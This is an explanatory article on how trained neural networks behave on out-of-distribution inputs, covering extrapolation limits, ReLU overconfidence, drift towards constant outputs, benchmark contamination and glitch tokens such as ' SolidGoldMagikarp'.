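# How trained neural networks behave outside their training distribution, and why it surprises people

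## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a network's training distribution?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Engineers choose the general form of the function and supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers, so engineers don't write the rule that connects input to output. The trained network often works very well on new inputs that resemble the examples, but it may not work well on inputs that don't resemble them. Researchers call those inputs *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

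### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that, with that function, the finished network is a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges, and that training shifts the pieces until they fit the data, which is literally curve fitting on a very large scale.

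Fitting needs a measure of error, the *loss*. Suppose there are N examples, each pairing an input x with a correct output y. Write f for the network, θ for its weights and L for the loss on one example. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent, which works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss depends only on the training examples. Engineers also test the network on data held back from training, but this data usually comes from the same source, so a good test score mostly shows that the network works well on inputs similar to the training examples.

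A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first *pretrain* the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that followed. They then *finetune* it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or pairs of answers that human raters have compared. A chatbot's behaviour therefore comes from at least two bodies of data that differ greatly in size and kind, which is one reason the word "distribution" is ambiguous for such models.

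### Outside, and how far outside

The *training distribution* describes what kinds of inputs the training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. A photo collection with ten thousand dogs and three okapis contains both animals, but another photo from the same source is much more likely to show a dog than an okapi. An *out-of-distribution (OOD)* input is one that would be very unlikely under the training distribution, so being OOD is a matter of degree. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs the network receives later.

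The input distribution can shift even when no individual input is unusual. Suppose the training inputs are numbers scattered widely around zero, and every number the network receives afterwards is very close to zero. The distribution is now much narrower, but none of the new numbers would have been unusual in training.

Shifts also differ in whether the right answers change. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a medical model moves to a hospital with different scanners. In a *concept shift*, the right answer itself changes, as when a new law alters the correct reply to an old legal question. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calling something a covariate shift helps only if the right answers stayed the same, and people often don't check this.

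A single number lies outside the training distribution if it is larger or smaller than every training value. Images and text have no such obvious edge. One could draw the tightest convex envelope around the training points and count everything beyond it as *extrapolation*, the word for generalization to inputs beyond the region that the training data cover. Freeborn recounts that Balestriero and colleagues examined this definition in 2021 and found that once inputs have more than about a hundred dimensions, almost every new one falls outside the envelope, including ordinary ones. François Chollet's alternative is to suppose that natural images lie near a much thinner surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns, and to ask whether a new image lies on that surface among the others. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right, but the envelope is close to useless for separating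 familiar inputs from strange ones, and nobody can specify the surface mathematically.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) avoided geometry in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained a second, deliberately weak model to tell training inputs from new ones, then recorded the average probability it gave to the new inputs being new. This score is 0.5 if the two sets look alike, because the model can only guess, and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. The method works for both photographs and product reviews and needs no theory of what the data look like, but it does need the training data. The score measures how easily a model can tell the two sets apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. For example, a date stamp in the corner of every new photograph would push the score towards 1.

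### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Take the sine function, the smooth wave that rises and falls between −1 and 1, and set beside it this polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The sine function's degree-9 Taylor polynomial is designed to match the sine closely around zero. Between −π and π, the two differ by at most about 0.007 and look like one line on a graph. But at 3π, the sine is 0 while the polynomial is about 796.

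In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two networks of identical design on the sine function, using only inputs from that window. The first network received x itself, and the second received sin x and cos x. Within the window, both had an average error of 0.3%, relative to the average size of the sine. Between π and 3π, the second network's error was still 0.3%, but the first's was 155.9%, worse than the 100% error of a network that always outputs zero.

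The second network was given the answer, since sin x was one of its inputs, but it was impossible to tell from the scores inside the window which network had this advantage. As x grows, the pair (sin x, cos x) goes repeatedly around a circle that the training data already covered, so the pair stays within the training range even when x is beyond π.

Behind the example stands a general fact: for any limited window of inputs, infinitely many rules agree inside it to whatever tolerance one likes and disagree without limit beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues also calculated how hard it is to tell two such rules apart. Suppose the data come from one of two candidate rules, and consist of n measurements, all inside the window. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the candidates there, and σ the size of the random noise in each measurement. Then whatever test one applies to the data,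 the chance of picking the right rule, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero and rises towards 1. If noise swamps the gap, the best possible test is barely better than tossing a coin. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015 when the inputs spread evenly over the window. With a thousand measurements and noise of 0.1, the ceiling is about 59%. Picking the rule with the lower training loss is one such test, and so is cross-validation, the common practice of repeatedly setting aside part of the data and scoring candidates on it.

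The formula rules something out only when the measurements are noisy. Without noise, the two curves are distinguishable in principle, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this was the case in their own sine experiment. The ambiguity still showed up in practice. In 300 trials, they used cross-validation inside the window to choose among four ways of representing the input. It chose the periodic one 81.3% of the time and wrongly chose a polynomial in the rest. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the window selected the periodic one every time.

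A trained network always outputs something, even when several rules fit its training data equally well. Whatever leads a learner to one of those rules rather than another is called *inductive bias*. It can come from the network's architecture, the form of the input, earlier training or the training procedure. Freeborn notes that many researchers suspect the training procedure of favouring simpler solutions. A person who saw one full cycle of the curve would probably continue it as a wave because of their own inductive bias. The network that received plain x did not share that bias, and its curve flattened out.

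A bias from earlier training can override the data. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a model pretrained to forecast time series, without retraining it. Given a stretch of the sine, it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%. Given the same stretch of the polynomial, it produced nearly the same wave, which was within 9.5% of the sine but 99.8% away from the polynomial. Its extrapolation was therefore accurate only when the sine was the true curve.

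This also happens with real images. The same researchers trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. They scored it on a scale from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfectly separating tumour from normal tissue. The network scored 0.998 on images from the training hospitals, but averaged 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its tissue by a different protocol. When the researchers re-rendered all the images in a common set of stain colours, the score for the unfamiliar hospital rose to 0.984. The first network had evidently learned something about colour that held in the three training hospitals but not in the fourth, and no one could have detected this from its score on the training hospitals' images.

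A network's good behaviour in training does not by itself justify expecting good behaviour elsewhere. That inference needs an assumption linking the two. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states the extreme case, that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

### What is outside for a model trained on the internet?

Someone can look through a training set of a few thousand labelled pictures and see what is missing, but hardly anyone can do this for the pretraining text of a large language model. People also use the label "out of distribution" (OOD) for several rather different things.

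The simplest kind of out-of-distribution input is a rare string, meaning text that seldom or never occurred in training. An extreme case is the glitch token, which is in the model's vocabulary but hardly appeared in its training data. Ordinary misspellings don't work as a test for models trained on internet text, because the internet is full of them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore trained a model from scratch, letter by letter, on simple children's stories that GPT-4 had written and that should contain essentially no typos. It then put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words, which controlled how much of the input was unfamiliar to the model. The experiment is limited by the model's tiny size and its narrow training data.

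An input may also count as outside the training distribution if it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) studies this case using artificial languages that each combine several rules, and compares how different architectures perform.

A third kind of out-of-distribution input comes from a new task. Researchers often compare such inputs only with the finetuning set and ignore the pretraining text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reviews work in which a model is finetuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on examples designed to expose reliance on superficial cues. The model may have seen every word and sentence pattern in such a test before.

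A deployed language model also encounters new situations, and *From Approximation to Emergence* lists new laws, prompt styles, software tools and users among them. It adds that training on human preferences also creates a shift. Raters judge answers from one version of the model, and stronger training on those judgments may lead the model to produce more answers unlike any the raters saw.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs "becomes ill-defined" for models that handle both images and text. The traditional test uses categories of object that were absent from training. But a model trained on a huge, loosely labelled slice of the web has no fixed list of categories, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models. Lin and colleagues propose to count an object as OOD if it is incidental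 to the scene or appears in an unusual form, since training gives such cases little weight. To find these objects, they look for ones that other image-and-text models match only weakly to their descriptions, and have people check the results. This risks some circularity, because a test built from what some models represent poorly will tend to be hard for others. It helps that they report only negligible overlap between the test set and the training data of open models.

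For years, the standard out-of-distribution test for image models was to add distortions such as blur and noise to clean photographs. But models trained on web images have seen plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found matching examples by searching a web-scale collection. Better scores on the old test may therefore reflect a smaller gap between training and test data rather than better generalization. Li and colleagues created six distortions that hardly anyone would post online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. On a standard statistical distance between image collections, the new test set was about 70 from the web images and the old one about 40. They also took models' lower scores on the new set as evidence that it was less familiar. This is weaker support, since a badly distorted picture is hard to recognize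 for reasons besides unfamiliarity. Still, their work shows that, with some effort, one can build a test that lies outside even a web-sized training distribution.

It is easy to wrongly believe that a text input lies outside a model's training distribution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They searched all of its finetuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that were worded differently from a test problem but whose solution would also solve it. They found at least one such equivalent for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming puzzles, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The filters that developers use to remove test material caught at most 6.5% of these equivalents.

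Training a model on near-copies of some test problems can also raise its accuracy on problems that have no near-copies in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned a model on rewritten versions of half the problems in a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy did not rise on a related test, but the model was close to guessing on that test before finetuning, so the comparison is unreliable.

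*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* uses the term without difficulty, referring to the "clear OOD nature" of the tasks people use pretrained models for. But when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was asked at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 whether language models generalize out of distribution, he replied by asking what the phrase means, according to the transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. With older translation software, he recalled, a sentence counted as new if it did not appear word for word in the data. Now, when a model does well on competition mathematics, people wonder whether someone once discussed the same idea on a forum. Sutskever eventually answered that models do generalize out of distribution to some degree, though probably less well than people.

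Much of the disagreement about whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) comes from not stating which distribution is meant. In 2022 Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separated four kinds of OOD data and warned that progress on one kind can be mistaken for progress on all of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise leaves the relevant distribution to be defined for each application. A legal question can be far outside a model's finetuning data and well inside its pretraining data. The reference distribution is clear for a small model with known training data, and for a finetuned model if one means the finetuning set. For the whole training history of a commercial language model, it makes sense to ask whether an input is OOD, but outsiders mostly cannot answer. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet tried a true hold-out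 even with open models, meaning a test set kept strictly apart from the training data, with the separation verified.

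## What do networks output far from their training data?

With a small network, researchers can move an input steadily away from the training data and record how the output changes. They have found that sometimes the network becomes almost completely certain of its answer, and sometimes its output drifts towards a fixed and often cautious default. Both findings hold because they concern different ways of moving away from the training data.

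### Why many networks end in straight lines

The *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that uses it produces a patchwork of finitely many flat pieces. Each piece is convex, so a straight path that leaves a piece never comes back to it. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight ray. The ray can cross only finitely many pieces, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on every output is a straight-line function of α.

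This has an odd effect on a classifier's confidence. A classifier first computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class. The *softmax* formula then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter. If there are two classes and their logits differ by d, the leading class gets a probability of

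1 / (1 + e^(−d))

On the last piece that the ray enters, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between classes k and j is therefore

α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

As α grows, the leading class's lead also grows and its probability tends to 1, unless another class ties with it for the steepest slope along the ray.

Suppose the input is a single number x and the two logits are 0.5x and −0.5x, so the gap between them is x. At x = 2 the network assigns the leading class a probability of 88%, and at x = 10 it assigns 99.995%. If all the training inputs lay between −3 and 3, they provide no evidence about x = 10, and the network is more confident there only because the gap between the logits grows with x.

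Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction, under a condition that an ordinary trained network would hardly ever violate. Dividing every logit by the same constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit. Hein and his colleagues also multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised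 the median factor to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

Not all classifiers are highly confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also considered an older design, the radial basis function network, which adds up bumps centred on the training points. Far from these points, all the bumps fade to zero, so the network assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities.

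Because a ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, its output along any ray must eventually follow a straight line, though possibly only very far out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to networks' predictions along rays in that region, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for two-layer networks of infinite width, the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray.

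Such a network therefore cannot continue most curves. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network continues roughly as 6x − 9 beyond that point. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

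If the true rule is made of straight pieces, continuing in a straight line gives the right answer. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value |x| over a limited range around zero can continue it beyond that range with almost no error. However, the training data must include every bend. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth. The network can represent all fifty, but if the training data covers only three, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

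Even a linear rule can be hard to learn when there are many inputs. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network recovers a linear rule everywhere if it has enough data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the training range became much larger. They connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of animal and background, and the network may extrapolate incorrectly in those directions.

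### The drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues started with realistic data rather than rays. Their central idea is the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each class in the training data. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a network that outputs both an estimate and a margin of uncertainty, it is the average answer with a wide margin.

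The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, including everyday photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. They tested the networks on blurred or noisy versions, sketches of the same objects, patients from other countries and reviews by other customers. The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. Across three different losses, the predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data.

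In the networks that also output a margin of uncertainty, the margins grew, which suggests that the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a weakening of the input's signal inside the network. A layer's weights produce a large result only if the incoming numbers line up with the few directions in which those weights are strong. Training makes familiar inputs line up well, but unfamiliar ones line up less well, particularly in the later layers, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The constants that each layer adds, called *biases*, do not shrink, so they come to largely determine the output. When the researchers set the signal near the end of a network to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

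If a familiar input produces logits of 4 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 98%. If the signal shrinks tenfold, the logits become 0.4 and 0, and the same class gets 60%. If the signal disappears, the class gets 50%.

The last figure assumes that the biases favour neither class. If nine in ten training examples belonged to one class, the network would drift towards 90% for that class. The default can therefore be a confident prediction when the training labels are unbalanced. For example, a screening model trained on scans that were 99% healthy could drift towards "99% healthy" on a scan that nobody can read.

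The default output also depends on the loss, and Kang and colleagues used this. They set a task in which a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored −4, and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. A network trained to predict the points declined more often as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training.

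There is much less evidence for transformers than for convolutional networks. DistilBERT was the only transformer in the main experiments, and it was tested on a single dataset. To make the shift larger, the researchers also kept only the unfamiliar reviews that it misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

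### Why both results can hold

Multiplying an image by ten leaves its pattern unchanged but, ignoring biases, makes every layer's output ten times larger. This happens because ReLU's output for 10z is always ten times its output for z. Even a weak match between the pattern and the weights is therefore amplified tenfold. Blurring an image or replacing it with a different one changes the pattern but keeps the pixel values in their usual range. The new pattern matches the weights less well, so the layers' outputs shrink. The theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit, and they note that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

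A general formula shows the same contrast. In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that the output of a network trained by gradient descent can be written as a sum over its training examples. In the notation of the previous section, with ℓₙ for the loss on example n and t for time during training, the final output for x is

f(x; θ_end) = f(x; θ_start) − (1/N) · Σ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) · (∂ℓₙ/∂f) dt

Kₜ(x, xₙ) measures how much the output for x moves when a small change in the weights moves the output for training example xₙ. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the training methods that engineers use in practice, which work on small random batches of examples.

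Scaling x up tends to make K larger, so the training examples push the output further. Replacing the content of x tends to make K smaller, but not zero. The last layer's bias is added to the output for every input, so it always contributes exactly 1 to K. If nothing else in x matches the training examples, training has changed the output by the same amount as for any other unmatched input. This explanation is only a sketch, because the extended formula assumes smooth functions and excludes ReLU.

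Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, connect the drift to the number of inputs. In infinitely wide ReLU networks with very many inputs of modest size, K is approximately constant, as a constant prediction requires. They add that their proof of runaway outputs relies on conditions that rarely hold with so many inputs, because most pairs of training examples then point in nearly unrelated directions.

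Experiments by Hein and colleagues showed the same drift several years before anyone named it. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on new digits, 82.1% on letters, 65.4% on clothing and 46.3% on smoothed noise. Because the ten digits are about equally common, the optimal constant solution would give each a probability close to 10%, so the network was still far from it even on noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence fell less, from 94.9% on new photographs to 82.5% on noise, so it also stayed far from the constant solution.

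The contrast between scaling and replacing is also not absolute. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise to valid pixel values, ordinarily trained networks still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Some inputs that produce extreme confidence are therefore valid images, though not natural photographs.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network go wrong, are the clearest exception to the drift toward the optimal constant solution. Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to noise images that would maximize the network's confidence. Average confidence reached 100% on all four collections, although the altered images still looked like noise. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, and its predictions were further from the optimal constant solution than for ordinary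 digits. The signal inside the network also grew, probably because the search finds the changes that line up with the weights.

Exceptions can also arise without anyone searching for them. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the faces, its estimates drifted towards the constant as expected. When they added speckled noise, the internal signal grew and the estimated ages went up. They weren't sure why, but suggested that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If that is right, people can't reliably predict the drift from how strange an image looks to them, because a corruption can resemble something the network responds to.

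### Smooth functions and normalization

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as GELU, which is common in transformers. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on x², and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly a sloped straight line on the other, so one might expect a network of them to flatten out on one side, but these 14 had some units that sloped on the left and others that sloped on the right. One network they examined closely output about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the true value at both points is 40,000.

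The older sigmoid and tanh functions level off in both directions, and so do networks that use them. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that, outside the training range, the output of such a network with a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast. The sine network of the previous section flattened out because it used tanh. The constant a network approaches need not be the optimal constant solution. In the x² experiment, a sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, whereas the average of x² over the training range is 3.

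A network's output far from its training data also depends on whether the network contains *layer normalization*, a standard part of transformers. This step subtracts the average from the numbers in a layer and divides the results by their spread. If the input grows tenfold, the spread also grows about tenfold, so the division cancels the growth. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits then stay bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. With batch normalization, another common technique, confidence can still tend to 1, because the logits are bounded only for the training data. Even with layer normalization, confidence can be very high, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives 99.995%.

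Ziomek and colleagues proved a more general version for infinitely wide networks. Without layer normalization, there is always some training set that makes the output of a fully connected ReLU network, averaged over the random initial weights, grow without limit. With one layer-normalization layer anywhere in the network, this average stays bounded for every training set. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent behaves, because a network with layer normalization can have other weights that fit the training data equally well but produce unbounded outputs.

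In a test on proteins larger than any in training, ordinary networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for those without it. On proteins of familiar size, the two kinds performed almost equally well. But Ziomek and colleagues warn that the bounded outputs of a network with layer normalization can still be wrong. If the true trend continues indefinitely in a straight line, the network without layer normalization may do better.

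### Extrapolation and the laws of physics

A physical law is useful because it holds far from the measurements it was based on. Dakhmouche and Gorji give the example of fluids, where a single set of equations covers both smooth and turbulent flow, but a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. Large models pretrained to forecast time series do well over short periods, but simple linear or seasonal methods have beaten them over long ones. As a partial remedy, Dakhmouche and Gorji combined small networks of different depths. This reduced the average squared error in continuing a sine wave from 1.172 to 0.082, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a tanh curve, which an ordinary network already handled well.

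Choosing a good form for the input may not be enough either. Aguilar and colleagues gave several models noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. They first took logarithms of the inputs and outputs, which turns this curve into a straight line. Ordinary linear regression then had an error of 3.2%, compared with 85.4% for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. TabPFN's error was high because its predictions stayed within the range of outputs it had been shown.

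Another possibility is to restrict what the network can learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's laws. When the researchers had it predict forces and fitted a formula to the results, the formula was nonsensical and changed from one sample of orbits to another. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained such a transformer to predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the earlier positions it received. It learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the immediate past, its internal representations came to reflect Newtonian forces. A planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, so a long history mainly gives the network other ways to fit the data.

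Networks that repair damaged images seem to rebuild an unfamiliar image from pieces of their training images, so their output neither grows without limit nor settles on a constant. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a formula for the output of these networks that uses only small patches of the training images. When a network trained on small pictures of faces was given very noisy images of other kinds, its output was very similar to the formula's.

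### What remains unproved for large models

Most of these theorems describe infinitely wide, fully connected, or single-input networks, which nobody deploys. Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers have the same limits as simpler networks, because every transformer block contains an ordinary feed-forward network. However, their claim about runaway outputs covers only networks without normalization, and transformers have normalization.

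Proofs also tend to cover extreme shifts rather than the moderate ones that matter in practice. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN and a similar model. They proved that when data is unfamiliar enough, retraining the model's last stage can reverse its predictions with less damage to its accuracy on familiar data. They used this result to build a warning system. The proof relies on a condition that failed at realistic levels of shift on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. The mechanism behind the proof still appeared on nine of the ten, so the theory may be broadly right without yet covering realistic shifts.

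Moving along a ray has no clear meaning for a language model, because a sentence cannot be multiplied by ten. Unfamiliar text differs from the training data in content, so the drift towards a constant is the more relevant of the two patterns. In pretraining, the optimal constant solution would be to predict each token at its overall frequency, with common words and punctuation ranked highest whatever the prompt. No theorem establishes whether a large model's predictions move towards those frequencies as its input becomes stranger, and finetuning would change the constant.

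## What happens when a language model meets text it was hardly trained on?

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two researchers on an AI safety training programme, discovered by accident that several language models could not repeat certain short strings. The most famous was " SolidGoldMagikarp". The failure has a fairly simple cause, but it seemed bizarre because people can easily copy a meaningless string. Language models have little trouble with other kinds of text that look much stranger to people.

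### How the strings came to light

A language model has a fixed list of tokens, its *vocabulary*. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, a model stores a list of numbers, the token's *embedding*, which is all the network receives when that token appears in a prompt. Tokens with related meanings usually have similar embeddings.

While developing a way to find prompts that lead to a chosen output, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped tokens with similar embeddings into clusters. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but kept getting the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (an opening space is part of the token). Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

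When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". They then tried twelve wordings of the request on a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions. They set the model to always pick the most probable next token. Some replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you", and others contained an unrelated word or spelled out a word that doesn't exist. The model replied "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot", and "They're not going to be happy about this" when asked to repeat " externalTo".

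They then tested the whole vocabulary. The model failed to repeat a few thousand tokens, and a second check with ChatGPT reduced that list to 374. Of these, 241 were mostly fragments of words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 produced the stranger behaviour, and people soon called them glitch tokens.

A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compares glitch tokens with other strings on three models with public weights. GPT-2 small repeated 21% of 85 glitch tokens, GPT-2 XL repeated 51%, and GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary, repeated 20%. They repeated 89%, 94% and 100%, respectively, of random nonsense strings of letters and digits. Those strings would look at least as strange to a person, so an odd appearance doesn't explain why the models failed on glitch tokens.

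### Why a token can go untrained

Several of the strings are usernames from a Reddit forum where members count upwards, one number per post. One member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Other strings come from the logs of computer games, the code behind online shops, and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons. Three seem to exist because that game once ran a promotion with an ice-cream chain. Nobody has traced the source of the string "?????-?????-".

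Engineers build a language model's vocabulary before they train the model, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. A username that occurs often enough in the sample therefore gets its own token. The engineers then train the model on different text, often with low-quality pages removed. If that text leaves out the pages containing the username, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in training.

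For GPT-3 this is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the data. Land and Bartolo (2024) could check part of it for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, they traced several of its long, hardly trained tokens to one document that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be, and several Swiss German tokens to a single file of solutions to a word game.

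Gradient descent changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the training text. If the token never occurs, its embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the engineers use *weight decay*, which slightly shrinks the weights at every step. For example, if each step removes one part in 100,000, about 5% of the original embedding is left after 300,000 steps.

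The model also needs a vector for each token in order to output it. Write h for the numbers that the network has computed just before its output, and uᵢ for the output vector of token i. The logit of token i is uᵢ · h, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ. Each step of gradient descent changes uᵢ by

−η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

where η is the step size and yᵢ is 1 if token i is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. If a token is never correct, yᵢ is always 0, so every step moves its output vector away from h. Over many steps, the vector comes to point away from the usual direction of h, and the token gets a very low logit almost everywhere. A request to repeat the token therefore fails for two reasons: its embedding carries little information, and training has made the model extremely unlikely to output it.

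The best evidence for this explanation comes from models that reuse another model's vocabulary. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from its training data. When Land and Bartolo tested its most suspicious tokens, they confirmed only 1% as glitch tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but different training data, and they confirmed about 18% of its most suspicious tokens. They also confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary, but not in GPT-2 itself.

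### What this explains and what it leaves open

The mechanism explains why tiny changes to a prompt can matter. *Could you please repeat back the string 'rawdownload' to me?*, a contribution to the discussion of the original discovery, points out that ChatGPT failed on "rawdownload" only when it was in quotation marks. The string is a single glitch token when it directly follows a quotation mark, but a space before it turns it into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download".

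It also explains why ChatGPT sometimes used the context to fill a gap. When one user asked it to repeat "2+5=ertodd", where "ertodd" is a glitch token, it replied "2+5=7". The image classifiers in the previous section drifted towards a constant output as their input's signal faded, but here only one token's signal is missing, so the model can still respond to the rest of the prompt.

But a missing signal does not explain why the replacement for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was "distribute", or why some replies were insulting. Nobody has explained the insults. As for the replacements, some glitch tokens may have received a little training. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", for instance, and that name would nearly always have appeared next to numbers in the counting forum.

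A few replies also changed between attempts, although the settings should have made them identical. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several replies were almost equally probable, so that tiny rounding errors determined which one the model gave. Others had seen such variation with ordinary prompts, so it isn't specific to glitch tokens.

### Detection and repair

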